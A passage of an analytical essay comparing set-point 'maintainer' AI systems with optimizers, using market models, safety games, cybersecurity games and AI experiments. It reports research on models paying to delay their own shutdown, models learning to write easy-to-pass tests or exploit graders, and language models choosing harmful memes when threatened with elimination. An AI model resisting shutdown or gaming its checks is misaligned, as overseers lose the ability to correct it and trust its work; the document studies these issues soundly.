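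A shrinking share can also raise a maintainer's cost per household. If the control software costs $10 million a year, a company serving one million households pays $10 per household, while a rival serving nine million pays $1.11. In this kind of market, losing share eventually leads to bankruptcy, unless small companies can buy the software together.

Where a few firms can influence the price, maximizing profit may not be the best way to survive. Schaffer points out in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm can gain an advantage by sacrificing some profit if its profit-maximizing rivals lose more. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both maximize profit, each sells 4 units and earns 16. If one then raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2, so that firm earns 12 and its rival earns 8.

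A maintainer might get this advantage without hostile intent. If its set point is to supply 6 units whatever happens, the rival's most profitable response is to cut its output to 3. The price then settles at 3, and the maintainer earns 18 to the rival's 9. But if the rival also commits to a high output, the price can fall to zero.

### What AI changes

Fast copying makes the market selection hypothesis more plausible. Dutta and Radner conclude that when founding a firm involves unrecoverable costs, the hypothesis holds only if people can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. The copied firms would still go bankrupt one by one, but new copies would replace them. Any delay in copying leaves some firms with slack. AI systems are quick to copy, but each copy needs chips and electricity, and copying a system doesn't transfer the original firm's customers. Copying is therefore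 more likely to narrow the differences between firms than to remove them. In the earlier example, if copying raised the return investors require from $1.20 to $1.47, a firm capable of $1.50 could keep back only 2 per cent of its payouts instead of 20.

Making firms cheaper to found can help or hurt non-maximizers. In Dutta and Radner's model, removing the unrecoverable cost of founding a firm gives non-maximizers room to survive, even if all firms are equally productive. Each firm then needs so little outside money at the highest return that investors have funds left over, so the required return falls. But the model leaves out the effect of new rivals on earnings. If entrants cut the waterworks' average earnings from $1 million to $0.2 million a year, its chance of surviving forever with an $8.4 million reserve falls from 98 per cent to 57 per cent, even if it pays its owners nothing.

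Outside funding mostly helps whichever design investors prefer. A maintainer can't count on outlasting a profit maximizer whose backers keep rescuing it. Patient backers could also keep a maintainer going for years while it earned less than its rivals. Blume and Easley's examples suggest that selection would then act on the investors first, and on the AI systems only through them.

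## Game models of a defender that only holds its ground

A waterworks with no commercial rivals may still have an enemy who wants to cut off its water. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied defenders who only want to stay where they are while an opponent picks the worst disturbance available. Their models give exact answers, but only because each model fixes in advance what the attacker can do.

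### A store that must never run out

In a *safety game*, two players take turns moving a token around a finite map of positions, some of which are bad. The defender wins if the token never reaches a bad position. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) describes this as a natural model of a controller that has to prevent failures however its surroundings behave.

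Suppose the waterworks has a store that holds up to 5 units of water and must never reach 0. Each day an attacker removes up to 2 units, and then a maintainer adds up to 2. A simple procedure finds the levels that the maintainer can defend:

1. Delete level 0, where the store has already failed.
2. Delete every level from which some attack empties the store, or leaves it so low that any refill ends at a deleted level.
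3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing more.

The first pass deletes levels 1 and 2, because a single attack can empty the store from either. The second pass deletes nothing. From level 3, the worst attack leaves 1 unit, and the maintainer refills the store to 3. From levels 4 and 5, the store also ends at 3 or higher. The winning region is therefore {3, 4, 5}, and the maintainer can stay in it by following the fixed rule "if the level is below 3, add 2".

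If the attacker can remove 3 units, the procedure deletes everything. The first pass deletes levels 1 to 3. The second deletes 4, because an attack leaves 1 unit and the maintainer can only get back to 3. The third deletes 5. The number of the pass is also the number of attacks that the store survives up to and including the fatal one:

| Starting level | Attacker removes up to 2 | Attacker removes up to 3 |
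|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Fails on the first attack | Fails on the first attack |
| 3 | Never fails | Fails on the first attack |
| 4 | Never fails | Fails on the second attack |
| 5 | Never fails | Fails on the third attack |

A bigger store would only delay the failure. With 1,000 units, the maintainer would lose a net unit a day and fail on the 998th attack. Its long-run survival depends on whether it can add as much as the attacker can take.

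The example also shows that a maintainer's set point has to be in the winning region. Levels 1 and 2 are in the safe region, since the store isn't empty, but a maintainer told only to keep the level above 0 would do nothing at level 2, and the next attack would empty the store.

### Holding out against a cleverer enemy

The maintainer can hold out forever from any level that remains when the deletions stop, because it can answer every attack by returning to one of those levels. From any deleted level, the attacker can force the store down to a level that was deleted earlier, and so on down to 0. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves the general theorem that in every finite game of this kind, one of the two players can force a win from any given position.

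A second theorem is that the maintainer needs no memory and can choose each reply from the store's present level alone. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) states a strong version, in which one table of replies works from every winning position. An algorithm can also solve these games in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the map. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such games, Fijalkow (2026) calls this algorithm the book's most fundamental result.

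Geeraerts and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a game that can be won without looking ahead, although it seems to need foresight. Two players take turns to put one or two balls into an urn until they have used all 8, and whoever puts in the last ball loses. The first player can win by always leaving 1, 4 or 7 balls in the urn. Whether the opponent adds one ball or two, the first player can reach the next of these numbers, and at 7 the opponent has to put in the last ball. The same pattern wins with 1,001 balls, however skilled the opponent is.

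A maintainer that does no planning can therefore withstand a far more intelligent attacker. Intelligence helps the attacker choose among its moves, but the procedure has already checked all of them. Within the model, the chance of failure from level 3 is zero, so even a system that minimized risk would have no reason to enlarge its store. To that extent, a winning region also avoids the dilemma about disguised optimizers.

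The guarantee holds only while the rules and strengths match the designers' assumptions. If the attacker finds a way to strike twice before each refill, it can remove 4 units a day while the maintainer adds 2, and even a full store fails on the second day. A faulty gauge can do as much harm. Suppose it reads 1 unit too high, and an attack takes the store from 4 to 2. The gauge shows 3, so the maintainer does nothing, and the next attack empties the store. A maintainer that refilled until the gauge showed 5 would survive this fault, because the real level would return to 4 after every attack. A set point well inside the winning region is an easy precaution against errors in the model, but a cleverer enemy is better at finding moves the designers left out.

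### How large the rule can get

The maintainer does no planning while it runs, but somebody has to work out its rule first, and for a real system that may be impossible. The map of a network of 100 computers, each either clean or infected, has 2¹⁰⁰ positions, or about 10³⁰. Geeraerts and colleagues stress that in the applications they study, the map is at least exponentially larger than the description of the problem, so a program may be unable to explore all of it or to store one reply for each position. They also show that even with the whole map available, finding the smallest adequate table of replies is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

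Their remedy is to use any natural order among the positions. In the urn game, positions whose counts differ by a multiple of 3 call for the same move, so a few entries can replace the full table. In the store, more water is never worse, so a single line covers every level. A simple maintainer copes well with disturbances that have this kind of order. An attack on a network is less ordered, because ten infected office machines may matter less than one infected pump controller.

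Some duties do require memory. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) studies games that forbid certain sequences of events rather than certain positions or moves. Suppose the waterworks may buy emergency water from its eastern or western neighbour, but never from the same one twice in a row. It then has to remember which one it used last. The paper proves that the memory required equals the size of the largest set of histories in which no history leaves open everything that another does. Here that number is two, since each purchase rules out buying from the same neighbour next time. A long list of such duties could require a maintainer to be somewhat more sophisticated than a thermostat, but remembering is still a much simpler task than planning.

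### When levels change continuously

Real pressures and water levels change continuously. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, handles such change by identifying the states from which at least one course of action keeps a system within its limits forever. When engineers add an opponent to the model, they often use *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which calculates the states from which the worst possible disturbance can force a failure. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that the calculation produces both this set of states and a control policy that keeps the system safe if it starts outside the set.

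The calculation gives each state a value V, the smallest margin of safety that the controller can guarantee up to some future time. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that if V is above zero, the controller can stay clear of failure throughout that time, and otherwise the disturbance can force a failure. The method is deliberately pessimistic because it lets the disturbance react instantly to whatever the controller does.

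Suppose a saboteur can drain the store at 3 units an hour while the pumps add 2. Starting from level x, the smallest margin over the next T hours is

V = x − (3 − 2)·T

A store with 5 units has a margin of 1 over four hours and −1 over six. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) notes that safety analysis has to check whether the disturbance can cause a failure at any time up to the deadline, not just at the deadline itself. The result still depends on the deadline chosen, so an engineer who checked only the next four hours would certify a store that the saboteur can empty in five. If the pumps can match the saboteur, the margin stays at x however far ahead the engineer looks.

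### Attacks that the defender can't see

In the store game, the players take turns and both can see the level. Without those conditions, a winning fixed rule may not exist. A rock-paper-scissors player who follows any fixed sequence loses to an opponent who knows it. In computer break-ins, the defender often can't see the system's true state, because the intruder takes care to leave every reading normal.

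van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, model such a contest as a game with one button for each player. Pressing your button gives you control of a shared resource, such as a computer or a password, if you didn't have it already. Each press costs something, and you find out who was in control only by pressing. A player's *benefit* is the share of time in control minus the average cost of the presses:

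benefit = share of time in control − cost per move × moves per day

Suppose the waterworks regains its control computer by reinstalling all the software exactly every ten days, and a break-in costs the attacker as much as two days of control are worth. If the attacker learns at each break-in when the last reinstall took place, it soon knows the timetable. It can then break in just after each reinstall and hold the computer almost all the time.

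Now suppose that the waterworks reinstalls at random, with the same chance every day and an average gap of ten days. The time since the last reinstall then gives no clue about the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply to this *exponential* schedule is to move at regular intervals, so it gains nothing from what it learns during the game. If it breaks in every δ days, its share of control is

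(1 − e^(−δ/10)) / (δ/10)

After subtracting the cost of 2/δ, its benefit is highest when δ is about 8.2 days. The waterworks is then in control 32 per cent of the time instead of almost never, for the same number of reinstalls. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| The waterworks reinstalls | Attacker's best reply | Waterworks' share of control |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days exactly | Break in just after each reinstall | Almost 0% |
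| At random, every 10 days on average | Break in every 8.2 days | 32% |
| At random, every 4 days on average | Break in every 6.7 days | 52% |
| More often than every 2 days | Give up | 100% |

Reinstalling more often helps the defender more than randomizing the timing. If the attacker can't recover the cost of a break-in before the next reinstall, it does best not to attack, even if it knows the timetable. The defender can afford to reinstall that often only if each reinstall is cheap. If a reinstall costs the waterworks as much as a tenth of a day's control is worth, reinstalling every two days uses up 5 per cent of the value of controlling the computer, and if it costs as much as two days' control, it uses up all of it. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend designs that make restoring a system very cheap, such as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an operator can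 rebuild from a clean copy.

If the attacker learns nothing during the game, reinstalling at a fixed interval from a random starting date beats every other schedule with independent random gaps of the same average length, even if the attacker knows that average. Against an uninformed attacker who breaks in every 8.2 days, a strict ten-day interval gives the waterworks control 41 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the exponential schedule. The exponential schedule does worse because it wastes some reinstalls by placing them close together. Van Dijk and colleagues found in experiments that, against an informed attacker, the defender does better by waiting a fixed period after each reinstall and then a random one.

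An attacker might also learn from experience. In *QFlip* (2019), a player uses reinforcement learning to adapt to an opponent whose schedule it doesn't know. Such a player can learn a fixed timetable, but if the timing is exponential it can learn at most the average interval, which the attacker in the table already knows.

FlipIt is also harder for maintainers than the store game because a hidden intruder leaves every reading in bounds. A maintainer that waits for a bad reading will never reinstall, so the maintainer's designers have to give it something else to maintain, such as the estimated chance that an intruder is present. That chance rises with time, so the maintainer can act even when nothing looks wrong. It can still work without planning, using a fixed rule and a source of random numbers.

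The attacker often has better information too. Someone who has stolen a password can try to log in to check whether it still works, but the owner who resets it doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it. Small repairs may also be too weak. In a variant that van Dijk and colleagues describe, patching the software removes an intruder who used a published flaw, but only a full reinstall removes one who used a secret flaw. A maintainer that always chose the smallest routine repair could keep patching a computer for years while an intruder controlled it.

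FlipIt is a very simplified game. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which applies it to disloyal insiders, still assumes that each move transfers the whole resource. Such models also score players by their average result over time. A waterworks that controls its computer 95 per cent of the time does well at FlipIt, but it may still fail at its job if an attacker needs only an hour to poison the supply.

### An attacker that grows

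Both kinds of defence assume that the attacker's strength stays the same. Suppose instead that a maintainer starts with ten times its attacker's strength and never grows, while the attacker's strength doubles every four months. The lead after t months is 10 × 2^(−t/4), which falls to 1 when t is 4 × log₂10, or about 13 months. A hundredfold lead lasts only twice as long. The table shows how much time a defender gains by growing more slowly than its attacker:

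| Defender's strength doubles | Tenfold lead lasts | Hundredfold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13 months | 27 months |
| Every 12 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| Every 6 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| Every 4 months | Forever | Forever |

The maintainer may get little warning. Suppose it can still add 2 units a day, while the attacker can at first remove only 0.2. After 12 months the attacker can remove 1.6 units a day, and the maintainer still replaces the whole loss every day. After 14 months the attacker can remove 2.3, and the winning region is empty. At that strength, a full store of 5 units lasts about a dozen attacks. Performance looks perfect until the set point is out of reach, as it does in Skogestad's chemical plants.

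Doubling an attacker's resources doesn't necessarily double the damage it can do. If removing ten times as much water takes a hundred times the computing power, the tenfold lead lasts 27 months instead of 13. The supply of chips, electricity and money also limits growth. A maintainer that starts far enough ahead might hold out until the attacker reaches those limits, but the maintainer's designers would have to guess where the limits are.

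### Parity as a set point

The obvious fix is to make strength one of the maintained variables. The waterworks' new set point might be at least as much defensive capacity as the strongest likely attacker has offensive capacity. A system with this set point, called *parity*, fits the definition of a maintainer because it stops building once it has caught up.

To keep parity with a rival that doubles every four months, the waterworks system would have to grow eightfold a year. Revenue from a city's water bills doesn't grow that fast, so the system would have to earn or borrow money elsewhere, compete for chips and hire engineers away from other firms. For as long as the race lasted, it would gather resources about as fast as the optimizer it was guarding against, and an outsider might be unable to tell the two apart. The rival would also control how much the system had to build, because by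 growing, or pretending to grow, it could make the system spend money on defence that should have gone to pipes.

A defender may need more or less strength than its attacker. Let p be the strength it needs for each unit of the attacker's. If defending is much easier than attacking, p might be 0.1, and the maintainer can stay much smaller than its rival, though it still has to grow at the same rate. If attacking is easier, p might be 2. The ratio matters even more when two maintainers guard against each other, because each one's strength is then the other's threat. Suppose they take turns setting their strength to p times the other's. If p is 0.5, each new strength is half the last, and both shrink toward zero. If p is 1.1, strength more than doubles in eight adjustments and keeps growing, because neither set point limits it.

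A value of p like 1.1 could come from ordinary caution. If each side can hide a tenth of its strength, a careful maintainer has to allow for what it can't see, even if parity would be enough. Two systems that aim only for safety could then produce an arms race that neither would have started alone. Inspections that let each see the other's real strength would bring p back to 1. So would a cap on total strength, but a large enough rival would beat a maintainer with a cap.

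A parity maintainer keeps some advantages of the original design. It has no reason to grow beyond what it needs to match its rivals, and it can stop growing, or even shrink, when they do. Its designers can restrict it to defensive equipment, as long as that is enough. An optimizer that won the same race would go on to use its lead. But the maintainer's restraint now depends on its rivals, and it has lost the modest size that made it attractive. Its owners would also have a system with the skills and resources of a large optimizer, so any fault in its stopping rule would be much more dangerous.

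### Copying the rival's strategy

A parity maintainer copies only its rival's growth, while the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith doubts, covers copying of every kind. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano defines it as the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of influence. The influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from an argument about board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

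Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. If people form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, they should expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence. If this assumption of equal effectiveness held for maintainers, they could match any rival's growth and keep their share.

A maintainer can't put all its resources into copying a rival's strategy, because it also has a job to do. One of the exceptions Christiano lists is that people care about things other than long-run influence. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources and the AI with 1. If people put only a tenth of theirs into gaining influence and the AI puts in everything, they compete with 9.9 units against 1, and the AI ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. A waterworks that spends nine-tenths of its income on supplying water has the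 same handicap against a rival with no customers to serve.

In comments on the post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences, including mistaken ones, will do worse than one that plans for the long term, and may be unable to copy a strategy its user can't understand. Christiano answered that the relevant preferences can include gaining flexible influence and staying in control of it. That makes the AI more competitive by broadening its task. The same change would turn "keep the pressure at 4 bar" into "keep the city able to secure its water in any future", and a system with that set point might never have enough influence to meet it.

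Copying the attacker's strategy doesn't help the maintainer in the store game. The attacker removes water, and a maintainer that also removed water would fail sooner. Copying would work only as a threat, and only if the attacker had its own store to lose. Christiano gives a similar exception for people, who can die in an engineered plague that an AI would survive. Carlsmith also lists such unique vulnerabilities among the ways the assumption can fail, along with moral limits on what an agent will do and a willingness to act without much reflection. A maintainer that protects something fragile and has to check its bounds before it moves has at least two of these disadvantages.

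Carlsmith's locust-like agents are the hardest case for a parity maintainer because they value growth for its own sake. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and it would build weapons whether or not anyone threatened it. Ordinary rivals in an arms race could agree to limit their arsenals because both would prefer smaller ones, but this agent has no such preference. A maintainer could therefore neither negotiate an end to the race nor wait for its rival to be satisfied.

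Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to start from, and that a majority can stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it. Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would probably require constraints on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents or limits on military growth. A maintainer would then be limiting the attacker's strength instead of increasing its own. Carlsmith warns that such control needs great foresight and could lead to tyranny or stagnation. The control would also have to apply everywhere if a very small group could do unlimited damage.

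How much of this a maintainer needs depends mostly on p. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this, and doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. A maintainer only has to win where its set point is, so it can stay small if its designers can choose a place that takes few resources to defend.

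## Experiments on performance and on competition in markets

The maintainer in the store game needs only the rule "if the level is below 3, add 2", and in the game models it follows that rule every time. A language model in charge of the store might sometimes break it. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can hold a set point, how much some kinds of restraint reduce their performance, and which agents do best when they compete for money or attention. Most of these experiments are small, and none of those described here has a maintainer compete with an optimizer.

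### Language models with set points

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple maintenance jobs. In the easiest job, the model had to keep one quantity at a target while random changes pushed it up or down by a few units. At each step, the model received the current value and its latest reward, and answered with an amount to consume. The reward fell if the quantity was too high or too low. Each model did each job in ten runs of 100 steps.

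Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two independent targets, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one quantity while neglecting the other. In one of GPT-4o mini's worst runs, the second quantity went like this:

| Step | Amount consumed | Distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 287 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 97 | 315 | 10,342 |
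| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

An agent following the rule "consume whatever is missing, otherwise nothing" would have consumed nothing at any of these steps. In another run, the same model was still close to the second target after 41 steps. It then began adding 3 or 4 units at most steps, whatever the level, and finished 227 above target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that models that started behaving this way usually didn't recover, although they had plenty of room left in their *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

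Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failure as a slide into maximizing a single objective without limit. This fits the behaviour, but the models were not maximizing their reward, since a good reward maximizer would have stayed at the target. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that a language model tends to imitate its own recent answers. The steps of exactly 5 in the table fit this explanation, because they look like a model continuing a number series. Another is that developers may train models on a simple weighted sum of objectives, where a model can often score well enough by pursuing one objective and ignoring the rest. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

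The slide also hurt the models at a task that suits an optimizer, dividing 10 units per step between two goods with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 149 of one good and 151 of the other after seven steps, but then put nearly everything into the first and finished with 1,076 and 154. If the value of each good were the square root of its amount, this would be worth about 9 per cent less than an even split. A hint about the need for balance helped a lot, but even with it GPT-4o mini finished one run with 125 and 1,105.

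Some runs had no such failure, and *BioBlue* gives examples rather than failure rates. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best current ones. The results are a reason to test a language model over long runs before giving it a set point, but they don't show that language models can't be maintainers. A waterworks could limit the damage by leaving the pumps to ordinary regulators and rejecting any instruction outside a fixed range. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention further work in a simulated grid that compares language models with standard reinforcement learning and suggests the two may share some of these weaknesses.

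### Homeostatic agents that share food

Yoshida and Man trained small neural networks on a homeostatic reward from the start, instead of describing the targets to a language model. In their simplest world, only one of two agents, the "possessor", has access to food. It can eat the food or pass it to its partner. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row. If the possessor never passes food, a partner that starts well fed lasts about 20 steps on average, out of a possible 2,000.

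An agent with food that regulated only its own hunger rarely shared, even when it could see that its partner was hungry. It learned to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own. With their numbers, an agent's drive is 2.94 higher when it is hungry than when it is well fed. Feeding a hungry partner therefore lowers the sharing agent's combined drive by 1.47, while missing a meal has a 10 per cent chance of raising it by 2.94, an expected increase of 0.29. Without the added term, sharing only raises the agent's expected drive.

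Possessors that had this added drive but couldn't see their partner's condition passed food very often, including when the partner didn't need it. Those that could see their partner's condition learned to pass food when the partner most needed it. Yoshida and Man found that sharing also depended on linked drives in two larger worlds where agents could move around. In some experiments, the possessor had to infer its partner's hunger from outward signs, which it learned to do from how its own hunger produced the same signs.

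These agents show that reinforcement learning can produce working maintainers, at least in very simple worlds. They also weaken the claim that maintainers make good trading partners. A maintainer may be predictable but useless to anyone else unless its designers include other people's needs among its set points. But the experiment did not include a maximizer for comparison, and a profit maximizer paid for each meal it delivered might have fed the partner just as well.

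### The cost of not seeking more time

An agent may also perform worse because it doesn't try to keep itself running. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that they would have no reason to resist being switched off. These agents still collect as much as they can in the time they have, so they are not maintainers. But they give up one common form of power-seeking, so the drop in their performance is some guide to how much restraint lowers an agent's performance.

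The agents move around a small grid collecting coins. In one example, an agent has two steps before it shuts down, enough to reach a coin worth 2. It can instead press a button that gives it one more step, and then reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary optimizer presses the button and gets 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 3 on average, which is 25 per cent less.

To train this behaviour, Cullen and colleagues let the agent play the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. A coin of value c earns the reward

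λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most an agent could collect in a run of that length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first four runs. In the fifth run, another long run multiplies the reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or 1.23. Since the agent can't remember which length it has overused, the best it can do is choose at random.

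Cullen and colleagues measured *usefulness* as the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. In 200 new grids, neutral agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75, which was 11 and 18 per cent higher than agents rewarded only for coins. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random stopped the neutral agents from fitting too closely to the training grids. A language model that answered written versions of the task scored the maximum of 1.0, as did its ordinary counterpart.

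This measure doesn't show how much an agent loses by being neutral. In the example, an agent that takes the 2 in short runs and the 4 in long ones gets a perfect score, even though it collects less than an agent that always presses the button. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and argues that putting more coins within reach of a longer run can make the loss as large as one likes. The number of coins lost can indeed grow without limit, but an agent that is equally likely to choose either of two lengths can't lose more than half of the best result, because it takes the long run half the time. If the long run were worth 200 instead of 4, the agent would average 101 and lose 49.5 per cent. With ten equally likely lengths, it could lose up to 90 per cent.

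Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximized the total would reliably choose to run longer, and they are trying to remove that preference. Thorstad replies that there isn't yet good evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe, so developers may be giving up a lot of performance for protection they don't need.

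The owners can avoid much of this loss in performance by deciding themselves how long the system runs. If an engineer presses the button before the run starts, a neutral agent collects the coin worth 4 every time. A neutral system running a waterworks would have no reason to buy a backup generator merely to keep its own computer on, but the city could buy one. The loss is harder to avoid when the system has to make such decisions faster than people can.

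The training is also only partly effective. A LessWrong post about the project, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes another test in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

A maintainer would have a different kind of drawback. If its target in the example were coins worth 2, it would take the nearer coin and stop, forgoing half the possible value even if its owners could use it. If its target were 4, it would have to press the button. Unlike a neutral agent, a maintainer can therefore have a reason to prolong its own operation when its job takes longer than the time it has.

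### Rewarding steps or results

Better-known experiments compare process supervision, which rewards each step, with rewarding only the result. They test training signals rather than AI that maintains processes, but they show when supervising training more closely reduces performance.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on reasoning steps and feedback on final answers led to similar numbers of correct answers on school mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers needed less human labelling, but correct reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a learned grader that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and trained graders to pick the best of many attempted solutions. A grader trained on individual steps picked a correct solution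 for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for one trained on final results. Training the step-based grader took about 800,000 human judgements of single steps.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had more success rewarding correct final answers than rewarding the steps that led to them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained mainly by checking its final answers automatically. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit the grader.

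*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when rewards for later results shape earlier steps. In one task, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under the MONA method, the model's reward for writing the tests came only from an overseer's opinion of them, so it gained nothing by making its later work easier. But the model can't learn a good plan that the overseer fails to recognize, so a method like this might never have found AlphaGo's move 37.

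Rewarding steps therefore didn't always reduce performance. It did the most harm when steps were hard to judge and results were easy to check, as in DeepSeek's mathematics problems. This is mildly encouraging for maintainers, because checking how far the water pressure strayed last month is about as easy as checking a mathematical answer. Developers could train a maintainer on that result without paying people to grade every valve adjustment.

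### A contest that penalized harm

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models compete for karma, the points that posts earn on Reddit. In each round, the models read about the same real event, and each chose a meme about it and a community to post it in. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. The models' instructions included a warning that edgy or offensive memes had a 30 per cent chance of being removed, which would lose the model karma. Models that chose the same community in a round earned less karma.

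| Model | Final karma | Share of choices that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

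The three least harmful models finished at the top and the two most harmful at the bottom, though the order in between is less regular. This seems to contradict Hendrycks's argument that restrictions put an AI system at a disadvantage. But the options that the restrained models gave up were bad ones. A meme with base popularity b earns 6b in the right community, and a harmful one loses 4b if moderators remove it. If the chance of removal is p, a harmful meme earns on average

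(1 − p) × 6b − p × 4b = (6 − 10p)b

At 30 per cent this is 3b, half of what an equally popular harmless meme earns. Harmful memes had a higher average base popularity (850 compared with 757), but Sakib and colleagues calculated that the best harmful meme was worth less than the best harmless one in all 98 events they used. Their figures imply that even with no removals, the best harmful memes would have earned only about 5 per cent more on average than the best harmless ones, so the payoffs gave a model little reason to choose harmful memes.

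Skill also affected the ranking. The top three are large, advanced models, while the bottom two are small ones that often chose harmful memes and understood the events less well. Sakib and colleagues estimated how much each model would have earned if it had replaced its harmful choices with its own average result from funny, harmless ones. Nine of the ten would have earned more. Gemma3-27B would have gained 25,048, closing about 60 per cent of the gap to the winner, so its harmful choices explain much of its poor result but not all.

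The models kept choosing harmful memes even though these scored badly. They chose them in 63 per cent of rounds after a removal and 35 per cent of other rounds. Part of this gap would appear even if no model reacted to removals, because the models that post the most harmful memes tend to have the most removals. Still, losing karma clearly didn't make them more restrained. A real market could shift towards restrained models if customers dropped the losers and copied the winners, but this tournament only ranked the models.

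In separate tests with three of the models, Sakib and colleagues changed one part of the instructions at a time. Telling the models to pursue karma aggressively didn't increase harmful choices, and neither did raising the target from 25,000 to 50,000. Telling them that they would be eliminated if they missed the 50,000 target increased harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent. Harmful choices earned no more under the threat than without it, so the models seem to have misjudged what would help them avoid elimination.

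If a maintainer's set point is its own survival, a threat to it might therefore push the maintainer into harmful and useless gambles. Removing the model's personal stake did not solve the problem, because models advising a client under the same pressure recommended harmful memes about 9 percentage points more often than they had chosen them for themselves.

### A trader rewarded for a rival's losses

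Harmful behavior was more profitable in a simulated financial market. A *market maker* is a trader who continually offers to buy and sell an asset and earns the difference between the two prices. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained a market maker, Agent A, to maximize its profit minus a penalty on the square of its stock of the asset. The penalty works like a set point of zero for the stock, so A is an optimizer that also maintains one variable. They then trained rivals with different rewards against it.

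| What the rival's reward favoured | Rival's average profit | A's average profit | A's share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | – | 506 | almost 100% |
| Its own profit | 275 | 193 | 37% |
| Mostly its own profit, partly A's losses | 285 | 172 | 33% |
| Only A's losses | 261 | 81 | 16% |

The hostile rival won most trades by offering better prices. Its offers averaged 1.5 away from the market price, while A's averaged 2.5 away, so customers gained from the attack. Compared with the rival that sought its own profit, the hostile one earned 14 less and cost A a further 111. This resembles Schaffer's argument that a firm can get ahead of its rivals by giving up some profit if they lose more.

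Agent A isn't a maintainer, but the result shows how a maintainer with modest needs could fail. If A's owners needed an average profit of 100 to stay in business, A would survive the rival that aimed for profit but not the one that aimed to make A lose. A firm that only has to cover its costs can ignore how rich its rivals become, but a rival willing to earn less to take its customers is still a threat.

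The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because Agent A had finished training before it met its rivals and couldn't learn to respond. The agents also had no influence on the asset's underlying price. In a further match, a hostile trader earned 234 against a profit-seeking trader's 105, whereas two copies of that profit-seeking trader earned about 220 each against one another. The hostile trader earned slightly more than a profit-seeker did in the same position, which suggests that the profit-seeker had not learned the most profitable prices. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the profit-seeker's own mistakes.

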